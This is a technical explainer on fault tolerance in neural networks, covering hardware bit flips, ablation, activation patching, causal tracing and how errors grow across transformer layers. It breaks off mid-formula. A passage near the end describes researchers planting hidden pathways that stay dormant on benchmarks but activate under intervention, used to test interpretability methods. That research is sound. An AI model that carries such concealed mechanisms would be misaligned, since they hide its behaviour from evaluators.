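# Fault tolerance and error propagation in neural networks

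## What is a fault in a neural network, and what would it mean to tolerate one?

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when some of its parts go wrong. A neural network has a great many simple parts, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through non-linear functions to produce the next layer's input. The values computed along the way are called activations. When a weight or activation is wrong, the next layer starts from a wrong input, and the error can die out, persist or spread until the output changes.

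Engineers long hoped that neural networks would be naturally fault tolerant, since brains lose neurons without apparent loss of function. Early evidence from artificial networks was mixed. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, review one result in which the Hopfield model, an early network for associative memory, tolerated losses of up to 40%, and others in which multilayer networks did not always survive the loss of processing units. If some neurons can fail without affecting the result, the designer could have left them out. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, argue that networks are nearly always over-provisioned because nobody knows the smallest network that would do. Training data give only a finite sample of the function the network should approximate, so builders use more neurons than they need.

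### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Much later work on model internals uses the description of the transformer from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then runs through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, whose heads work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately through a wide layer of neurons. Heads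 and MLPs never overwrite the stream. They take it in and add something to it:

x′ = x + the sum over heads of head(norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

Here x is the stream before the block, and "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. After the last block, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

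If an attention head adds *a + e* to the residual stream instead of the correct vector *a*, the stream just after it is off by exactly *e*. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. So the error does not fade on its own, and every later layer takes it in with the rest of the stream. The error may also disturb more than one feature, because networks can hold more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions (superposition).

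To generate text, the model runs through all its layers, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Each run is called a forward pass. In every pass, attention uses certain values from earlier tokens, which the model stores in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. An error can therefore spread to later layers within the same pass, and to later passes through the cache and the generated text.

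### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define the main terms of dependable computing in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is the event of a system's service deviating from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. They stress that many errors never reach the output. A fault may not even produce an error. For example, a corrupted weight has no effect on an input for which the activation it multiplies is zero. Under these definitions, fault tolerance means avoiding failures in the presence of faults. It differs from robustness to noisy input, where the data are bad but the system's parts all work correctly. Kulakov and colleagues complain that people often confuse the two.

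These definitions assume a specification of correct service, but no one has specified what an individual component of a neural network, such as an attention head, should output. So researchers mostly use the undisturbed network as the standard. A fault then occurs when a component gives a value it would not otherwise have given, and an error is the difference between a value in the disturbed network and the same value in the undisturbed one. A fault that happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one still counts as a fault.

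Whether a fault causes a failure depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) sorts the results of hardware faults into three groups: masked faults, which leave the output unaffected; crashes; and silent data corruption, which is any change to the output without a warning, even of a single token. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, instead judged whether the task was completed. They corrupted one weight at a time in models running as agents, which call software tools in a loop. Of the faulty Qwen3.6-27B runs that contained a malformed tool call, 24.4% still completed the task, for instance because the agent issued a corrected call after the first had changed nothing. Such a run counts as silent data corruption by the first paper's standard but as a success by the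 second's. Runs in which the model repeated a single token up to its output limit never recovered.

The simplest fault is a component that outputs zero. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call such a neuron crashed, and Kulakov and colleagues simulate a broken connection by setting its weight to zero. A component can also stick at some other value, as a damaged memory cell does, or its value can be roughly right but noisy. Experimenters often add noise deliberately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a standard method that adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. A fault can also flip a bit in a number, and the size of the resulting change depends on which bit flips.

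The harshest assumption is that a faulty neuron can send any wrong value, which is known in distributed computing as a Byzantine fault. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if there is no limit on the value it sends, because a neuron in the last layer can always send a number large enough to outweigh everything the others contribute. In real hardware, the number format limits the value, but only loosely. The common 16-bit format float16 goes up to 65,504, well above nearly all ordinary activations.

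Theoretical work tends to assume that faults occur independently. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), for example, assumes that each stored bit flips with the same probability *p*, regardless of whether its neighbours flip. It also warns that real memory has stuck cells, bursts of errors and failures of whole lines, and that such correlated faults can distort an entire layer more than a model of independent flips would predict.

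### Weights and activations

A wrong weight affects every later pass, while a wrong activation affects only one. A temporary hardware fault that flips a bit without damaging the chip is called a "soft error". The name somewhat obscures this difference, because the disturbance is brief, but if it hits a stored weight, the wrong number remains until something reloads the model.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared faults in activations and weights by flipping single bits in three open-weight models. The intact models averaged 42.43% accuracy on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Accuracy fell to 40.18% when the flip was in an activation during prompt processing, and to 38.23% when it was in a weight. In their account, an activation fault that leaves the current token unchanged usually has no further effect, whereas a faulty weight keeps disturbing each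 new token. The exception is the key-value cache, where a fault during prompt processing can leave wrong values that every later pass reuses. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, where only the first generated token decides the answer, the two kinds of fault did comparable harm.

A fault that persists is also easier to catch. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of corruption during training, points out that storage usually has error-correcting codes. An arithmetic error, by contrast, leaves no trace for a later check to find. Error-correcting codes also affect how researchers should simulate memory faults. Rubey and colleagues flip two bits per weight because the codes in modern GPUs can correct a single flipped bit. Huang and colleagues flip only one because, they argue, some chips and some on-chip memory lack full protection, and a single flip is the smallest disturbance one can study.

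### Breaking a component on purpose

Hardware faults are rare and can occur anywhere, so researchers find out which parts a network can lose by deliberately overwriting a component's output and letting the rest of the network run. This is called ablation. The component can be as small as a single neuron or as large as an entire layer, and the choice determines how many components there are to test. The five models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

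*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the usual ways to replace a component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero at every token position. Mean ablation replaces it at each position with the component's average output there over 20,000 sampled inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly drawn input. Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, the general technique of replacing an activation in one run with its value from another.

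Mean, zero and resample ablation cause errors of different sizes. If a component's average output is *μ* and the average squared distance of its outputs from *μ* is *v*, mean ablation causes an average squared error of *v*. Zero ablation causes *v* + |*μ*|², which is much larger if the component has a large constant part that later layers depend on. Resample ablation causes 2*v*, since both the true value and its replacement vary.

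Besides size, it matters whether the component normally produces the replacement value. A resampled value is one it does produce, so later layers are likely to handle it normally, while zero may be something they never meet. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remark that an activation of zero has no special meaning to a model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers outside their normal range, and that preserving the network's performance under zero ablation required keeping more of the network. Some of the damage after a zero ablation may therefore come from zero being an unusual input for later layers.

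Removing any large set of components will also do some harm, whatever their function. Li and Subramani control for this by ablating the set of interest, then a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. They count only the accuracy lost beyond that lost with the random set as evidence that the set of interest mattered.

### How much damage?

Accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right, is the most familiar score and the closest to what users care about. Perplexity suits running text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda subtract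 the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the entire output distribution with that of the undisturbed run. It is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is the token's probability in the undisturbed run and Q its probability in the disturbed one. It can be computed without a right answer, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

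These measures can disagree. For example, three units might each contribute a third of a signal, with the next step outputting "yes" if the signal is above 0.5. With all three working, the signal is 1. If one unit outputs zero, the signal falls to 0.67 and the decision stays the same without any repair, so accuracy does not change. But the margin over the threshold, which is the counterpart of a logit difference, drops from 0.5 to 0.17, and losing a second unit leaves a signal of 0.33 and flips the answer. The measured damage also depends on the type of ablation. If the units are active on half of all inputs, each contributes a sixth on average, so mean ablation of one unit would leave a signal of 0.83 and understate the damage.

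Heimersheim and Nanda warn against using accuracy and other all-or-nothing scores to find out which components contribute to a task. Most tasks depend on many components, and these scores credit only the one that happens to push the output past the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, but it can rise because the wrong answer became less likely, with no gain for the right one. KL divergence registers every change, including harmless ones. Accuracy is also less informative when the intact model performs poorly. On XCOPA, a reasoning test in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, the models of Huang and colleagues scored close to chance, and faults had little measurable effect because there was little performance to lose.

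El Mhamdi and Guerraoui make tolerance itself into a number. A network tolerates *N* faulty neurons if its output stays within a distance *ε* of the target *whichever N neurons fail*. For a network with one layer of neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, they prove that it tolerates *N* crashes if

*N* ≤ (*ε* − *ε′*) / *w*

where *ε′* is the error that the intact network already makes and *w* is the largest weight from a neuron to the output. In the three-unit example the slack is just under 0.5 and each weight is a third, so the ratio is just under 1.5 and the network can lose one unit. This is a guarantee for the worst case. Experiments that inject faults at random places measure something closer to the average case, and a network can do well on average while a few of its components are indispensable.

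### Four things that "tolerated" can mean

When ablating a component hardly changes the output, at least four things could explain it, and each can be illustrated with three units.

| What happened | In the three-unit network | What else an experimenter would find |
|---|---|---|
| The lost part did not matter | A fourth unit, which contributes nothing, fails. The signal stays at 1. | No effect on the output by any measure |
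| The work was shared | One of the three fails. The signal falls to 0.67. | The margin shrinks by the lost part's share, and the other units give the same values as before |
| Another part compensates | One fails and the other two rise from a third to a half. The signal is 1 again. | Other components' outputs differ from those in the undisturbed run |
| The error is removed | One fails, and a later step resets any signal above 0.5 to 1. | The error is large just after the fault and smaller in later layers |

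Accuracy is not enough to tell these cases apart, so an experimenter needs a continuous measure of the output and has to examine the intermediate activations. Calling the network redundant doesn't distinguish them either. Avižienis and colleagues note that it is difficult, if not impossible, to build a system without any redundancy, and that unintentional redundancy can stop an error from causing a failure just as deliberate redundancy can. A network that survives a fault therefore doesn't necessarily have a backup mechanism.

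The cases differ most in what they imply about the next fault. Losing a part that did not matter leaves the network as safe as before. When parts share the work, losing one leaves less margin. Kulakov and colleagues caution that one cannot predict the effect of several simultaneous faults by adding up their individual effects, since the network can survive losing any one of the three units but fails if it loses any two. Compensation lasts only as long as the compensating part works. Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when later components change to offset an ablation. It also misleads experimenters by making an important head look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR-gate, where either input is enough, so knocking out one head shows little or no effect.

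Actively removing errors is the most general protection, because the correcting step need not know which unit failed, but it too has a limit. A step that pushes signals above 0.5 up to 1 will presumably push those below 0.5 down to 0, so after two losses it would turn the remaining 0.33 into a definite "no".

Avižienis and colleagues observe that masking faults can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, so designers usually combine masking with error detection. Someone who monitored only the three-unit network's decisions would have no warning after the first loss.

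## How are activations corrupted to find out what a component does?

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which components produce that answer. The researcher could set a component's output to zero, but this removes everything the output encodes, which may include that the text is in English or that the sentence is about a location. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copies one activation from one run into the other. Whatever the prompts have in common stays in place, so a change in the output should reflect the difference between the landmarks. If the second prompt were an Italian version of the first, the same procedure would show where the model represents the language of the text, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

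The copying can go in either direction. Noising, which need not involve random noise, puts a value from the corrupted run (here the Louvre) into the clean run (the Colosseum) to see what breaks. If "Rome" disappears, the clean value was necessary for the answer. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to see what recovers. If "Rome" comes back, that value was sufficient to restore it. Noising amounts to injecting a single fault into a working network, whereas denoising corrects an error in one place after it has spread.

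### Causal tracing

The best-known denoising experiment is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for the place where a model recalls facts. They took GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 factual prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). Each prompt goes through three kinds of run:

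1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise, with three times the embeddings' standard deviation, to the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. Over ten samples of noise per prompt, the average probability of the right answer fell to 8.47%.
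3. In the restored run, the embeddings are just as noisy, but at one token position and after one layer the researchers put back the residual stream's value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The drop from the first run to the second is the total effect, reported as 18.6 percentage points. The rise from the second to the third is the indirect effect of the restored state. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where a clean value helps most.

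Restoring the state helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model outputs its answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring its state after layer 15, one vector among hundreds, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the damage. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately, ten consecutive layers at a time because single layers had negligible effects. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

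They also restored a state while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the MLPs in between must be essential to processing the subject. They hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the procedure, with the same noise scale, to four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. All four showed the same pattern, with an early site dominated by MLPs and a late one dominated by attention.

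### Noise or another word?

Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, a third of what they used, did too little damage for the method to work. GPT-2 XL can mostly still recall a fact when the error in the subject's embeddings is about as large as the normal variation between tokens, which is a sign of tolerance. But because the method needs more noise than this, its map comes from a model under very severe disturbance.

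Zhang and Nanda tested whether a gentler corruption would give the same results. Instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with another of the same length in tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", in 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. With token replacement, the peak barely stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

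Restoring several layers together raised the peak further. In a replication of the original set-up, restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers may have a joint effect that none of them has alone, and restoring a window also stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. A peak in a windowed map is therefore weak evidence about any single layer.

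Noise and token replacement don't reliably locate the same parts of a model, but that doesn't make the noise results wrong, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim it does. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the more concentrated map.

Noise and token replacement also gave different results for attention heads. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Researchers had already worked out by hand which heads of GPT-2 small do this. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if restoring it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average. Measured by probability, token replacement detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, while noise detected only two. Noise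 detected one of the two heads that register the repetition, while token replacement detected neither.

Both methods found at most one of the three "name movers", the heads that copy the right name into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Someone who tried only the earlier corruption could easily have concluded that two of the most important heads in the circuit hardly mattered.

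The type of corruption also limits which heads a given measure can detect. A few heads lower the probability of the right answer, so restoring them should reduce it. Token replacement had already brought that probability down to 0.03, where it could hardly fall further, and the measure detected only one of the two known heads of this kind. With noise, the probability started at 0.13, and the measure detected both.

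### Values the model never produces

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model more than it should. In clean runs, the name mover heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement preserved this pattern, with the two names exchanging roles. Under noise, the heads placed 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean activations of the heads that normally control the name movers. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently also caused damage that restoring those heads could not undo.

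A model normally receives only embeddings from a fixed table with one entry per token. If the added noise has three times the standard deviation of these embeddings, it has nine times their variance, so about nine tenths of a noised embedding's squared distance from the average embedding is noise. Normalisation brings the vector back to a standard size, but it still points in a direction that no token has. Training on real text did not determine what later layers should do with such an input.

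Patching with real activations reduces this problem but does not remove it, because values that are normal separately can be abnormal together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons, measured from some centre, always lie within a circle of radius *r*. One input gives (*r*, 0) and another gives (0, *r*). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second produces (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle because it is *r*√2 from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common types of intervention in real networks, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

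Such a shift may be harmless, for example if the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part of a vector to zero. Grant and colleagues call a shift "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. A patch can then make the model produce the expected answer through a mechanism unrelated to the one it normally uses.

### Choosing a less misleading replacement

Researchers who ablate components face the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) mentions an argument that average activations, like zeros, are too far from any activations the model could produce.

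*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information that the output carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the information that the replacement carries instead. For example, an activation from another prompt may point to the wrong name or contradict the information from other components. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model depends on the component.

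The proposed remedy is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, and to find that constant by gradient descent. Because a constant carries no information about the particular input, the replacement removes all the information the component's output carried about it. No other replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does the average of the damage its possible values would do, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful value.

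On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused, for the median component, 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. The comparison with mean ablation is the most surprising, since the mean is the constant that minimizes the average squared error in the component's output. Evidently the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, and how later layers process the error matters more. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated doses of a single intervention.

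I would not conclude that networks are nine times as tolerant as zero ablation suggests.

Hardware faults leave arbitrary values rather than the least harmful ones, so spoofing is part of the damage they cause. Optimal ablation measures only how much the network depends on the information a component supplies.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* also repeats causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject embeddings. The constant removed more information, reducing the probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% under noise. The map also became sharper. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best window under noise recovered 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. In Zhang and Nanda's comparison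 of MLPs, however, noise produced the sharper peak, so older results have no simple correction.

### OR gates and AND gates

Even with an ideal replacement value, the direction of patching determines which components a test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. Here, 1 stands for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value. If C is an OR gate, it is 1 when at least one input is 1, and if C is an AND gate, it is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

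| Run | A | B | C = A OR B | C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the OR gate, noising either A or B alone leaves C at 1 because the other input still works. Both inputs therefore look unnecessary when tested one at a time, although losing both would break the output. Denoising either one changes C from 0 to 1, so this test detects both. With the AND gate, noising detects both inputs because corrupting either one breaks the output, but denoising one has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

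Noising A and denoising B both leave the gate with A at 0 and B at 1. The only difference is that the researcher compares the result of noising with the clean run and the result of denoising with the corrupted run.

Ordinary ablation is a form of noising, so the components that a network can lose one at a time will include redundant ones as well as useless ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the asymmetry to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for connections once by noising and once by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to what they call ADDER gates, where each input contributes a share. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as expected of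 redundant parts, while the AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

How common each type is remains unclear. Some ADDER connections are misclassified if one search returns many more connections than the other, and the proportions of each type also changed with the search algorithm.

Denoising can also miss components that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising either word's embedding, the head or the neuron breaks the answer, but of these, only denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. Similarly, the clean state that causal tracing restores after layer 15 includes the results of all the earlier layers, so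 restoring it shows that the information is present there but not which layer put it there.

### What a corruption test can establish

If noising changes the output, then the output depends on the value that changed, for the prompts tested and with the rest of the network intact. Noising only tests what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which can reveal components that distinguish the two people but not those that make the answer a country, since both answers are countries.

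A negative result establishes less than a positive one, and combining noising with denoising doesn't always help. A backup that stays dormant until the main component fails is harder to find than the inputs to the OR gate, which are both active in the clean run. Noising the backup changes nothing, and denoising it should restore nothing either, since it is dormant in the clean run too. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model.

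One way to find backup components is to ablate the main components first and then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining one grows. A test used the three name movers of GPT-2 small and eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model. The method requires knowing the main components in advance and tests only for their backups.

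The size of an effect is also hard to attribute to one component. In the OR gate, corrupting A has no effect when B is clean and a complete effect when B is corrupted, so no single number measures the importance of A. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that ordinary patching scores include such interactions between components. They prove that the interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible where the model is nearly affine, meaning that its output changes in proportion to the change in the activation. This favours small corruptions, but the early experiments with weaker noise showed that a corruption that is too small leaves no damage to trace.

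A basic control is the identity patch, which copies a run's own activation back into the same run. If the output changes, the patching procedure itself is disturbing the model. Two of the five models in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed this check, and their patching results correlated only weakly or unstably with other measures.

It is harder to tell whether a successful patch worked through the model's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could identify the patches that had succeeded only because of these pathways by switching the pathways off.

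The distance between a patched activation and natural ones was useless as a warning sign. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. A better check was to rerun the model while holding later neurons within the ranges they show in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappeared.

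In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is only partly reassuring about ordinary patching, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the false successes when Liu and Chen planted pathways that used unusual combinations of individually normal values.

Methods that search for the most effective direction to patch require more caution. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes relied mainly on a planted pathway that pushed neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction it would normally have found in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its remaining successes on a grammar task relied on out-of-range activity. Without a planted pathway, they could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

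## Does an error grow or shrink as it passes through the layers?

An error in the residual stream does not fade on its own, and it changes what every later layer adds to the stream. Whether the error grows depends on how these changes combine with the error already there.

### The gain of a layer

Write a block of the network as *x′* = *x* + *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is everything the block's attention heads and MLP add. If the stream is off by a small vector *e*, the block adds approximately *f*(*x*) + *Je* instead of *f*(*x*). Here *J* is the Jacobian of *f*, the matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. The error after the block is therefore

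*e′* ≈ *e* + *Je* = (*I* + *J*) *e*

The identity matrix *I* carries the old error forward, and *J* adds the change in the block's own output. After *L* blocks, the error is the product of all these matrices applied to the original one:

*e*_L ≈ (*I* + *J*_L) … (*I* + *J*₂)(*I* + *J*₁) *e*₀

The gain of a layer is the length of the error after it divided by the length before it. Because gains multiply, even small departures from 1 matter in a model with 32 layers:

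| Gain per layer | Final size of an error of 1 in the input | Largest total if each layer adds a new error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 201 |

An error that enters at a later layer has fewer layers left in which to grow. With a gain of 1.1 per layer, an error that enters after layer 24 only doubles by the final layer.

The gain depends on the direction of the error as well as on the strength of the layer's response. Suppose *Je* is a tenth as long as *e* at every layer. If it points the same way as *e*, the gain is 1.1, and the error grows by a factor of 21 over 32 layers. If it points the opposite way, the gain is 0.9, and the error shrinks to about 3% of its original size over the same depth. If it is at right angles to *e*, the gain is √1.01, or about 1.005, and the error grows by 17%.

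In trained models, layers change an error's direction as well as its size, so it does not simply keep growing along one direction. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians came in complex pairs, which means that a layer rotates an error within a plane while stretching or compressing it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that training made each layer of the Pythia models stretch errors more, but that consecutive layers became less aligned in the directions they stretch. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretches together therefore overstates how much the whole network can stretch an error.

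The usual summary of repeated growth is the Lyapunov exponent, the average natural logarithm of the gain per step:

*λ* = (1/*L*) ln(|*e*_L| / |*e*₀|)

An error grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative. A gain of 1.1 per layer gives an exponent of 0.095, and a gain of 0.9 gives −0.105. In the classical theory the number of steps goes to infinity, but a network has a fixed number of layers, so researchers use a finite-time version. For example, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to a language model from a layer halfway through to the last one.

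*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from which such exponents can be calculated. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it reports the gain from the input embedding to the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The gain was 615 in the most sensitive direction, 31 in the fiftieth most sensitive and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the least sensitive of the 4,096. These correspond to average gains per layer of 1.22, 1.11 and 0.54, or exponents of 0.20, 0.11 and −0.61. So even for one model and one prompt, whether an error grows or shrinks depends on its direction.

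### What each part of a block does to an error

All these gains measure the absolute size of the error, but the output depends mostly on its size relative to the stream. If both grow by 10% per layer, the error ends up 21 times as large but is still the same fraction of the stream. The final normalisation, just before the logits, cancels the shared growth.

The normalisation before each layer is usually RMSNorm, which divides the stream *x* by its root mean square *s*. Its Jacobian is

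(1/*s*)(*I* − *xx*ᵀ/|*x*|²)

The bracket removes the part of an error that points along *x*, and the factor 1/*s* shrinks the rest if the stream is large. An error that only lengthens the stream therefore does not change the next layer's input. It still does harm because the residual connection carries it forward, so whatever later layers add makes up a smaller share of the stream.

This formula holds for small errors. A flipped bit can produce an error a hundred times as long as the correct stream. Normalisation still scales their sum to the standard size, so the resulting input is almost entirely error, and the correct signal shrinks to about 1% of its normal strength.

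Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured the parts of a block separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model. They found qualitatively identical results in the larger Phi-4-mini-instruct.

| Part | Effect on a small error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Mixes errors from different tokens and changes the attention pattern | Largest gain above 1 in every layer |
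| MLP | Passes each token's error through a wide non-linear layer | Largest gain above 1 in every layer; average squared gain above 1 in all but the first few |
| Normalisation | Removes the part along the stream and divides the rest by *s* | 1/*s* for the part that remains |
| Residual connection | Carries the error forward unchanged | Exactly 1 |

An error can pass through attention in two ways. First, it can pass through the token vectors that a head combines. If the attention pattern is fixed, the head takes a weighted average of these vectors and transforms it with its weights. Averaging can spread an error to many tokens, but it cannot make the error at any token larger than the largest original error. Second, the error can change the attention pattern, so that the head takes information from the wrong tokens. This would not happen if each token attended to a single other token with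 complete certainty, but Jaca and colleagues found that attention stayed well spread out. The largest gain of attention also rose roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

Errors need not grow explosively even if both attention and the MLP amplify them in every layer, because these gains apply to normalised inputs. If normalisation divides the stream by 10 and the MLP has a gain of 3, an error in the stream changes the MLP's output by only 0.3 times the error's size, and that change may point in any direction.

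Jaca and colleagues disturbed one token's embedding and followed the disturbance through complete layers. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank in the last few. They suggest it shrinks at the end because the model is committing to a next token, but they did not test this.

They also varied the initial size of the disturbance. Its size in the middle layers was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, close to the first-order rule's prediction of 1. The rule thus works well for small errors in a real model, until they are so small that 16-bit rounding hides them.

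### Why worst-case bounds are so high

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use the same layer-by-layer multiplication to prove a guarantee for networks of several layers. Their networks are simpler than transformers, with neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and neither residual connections nor normalisation. If *f*_l neurons fail in each layer *l*, the output changes by at most

*Fep* = *C* × the sum over layers *l* of [ *f*_l × *K*^(L−l) × *w*_out × the product over later layers *m* of (*N*_m − *f*_m) *w*_m ]

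*Fep* stands for forward error propagation, and its factors are as follows:

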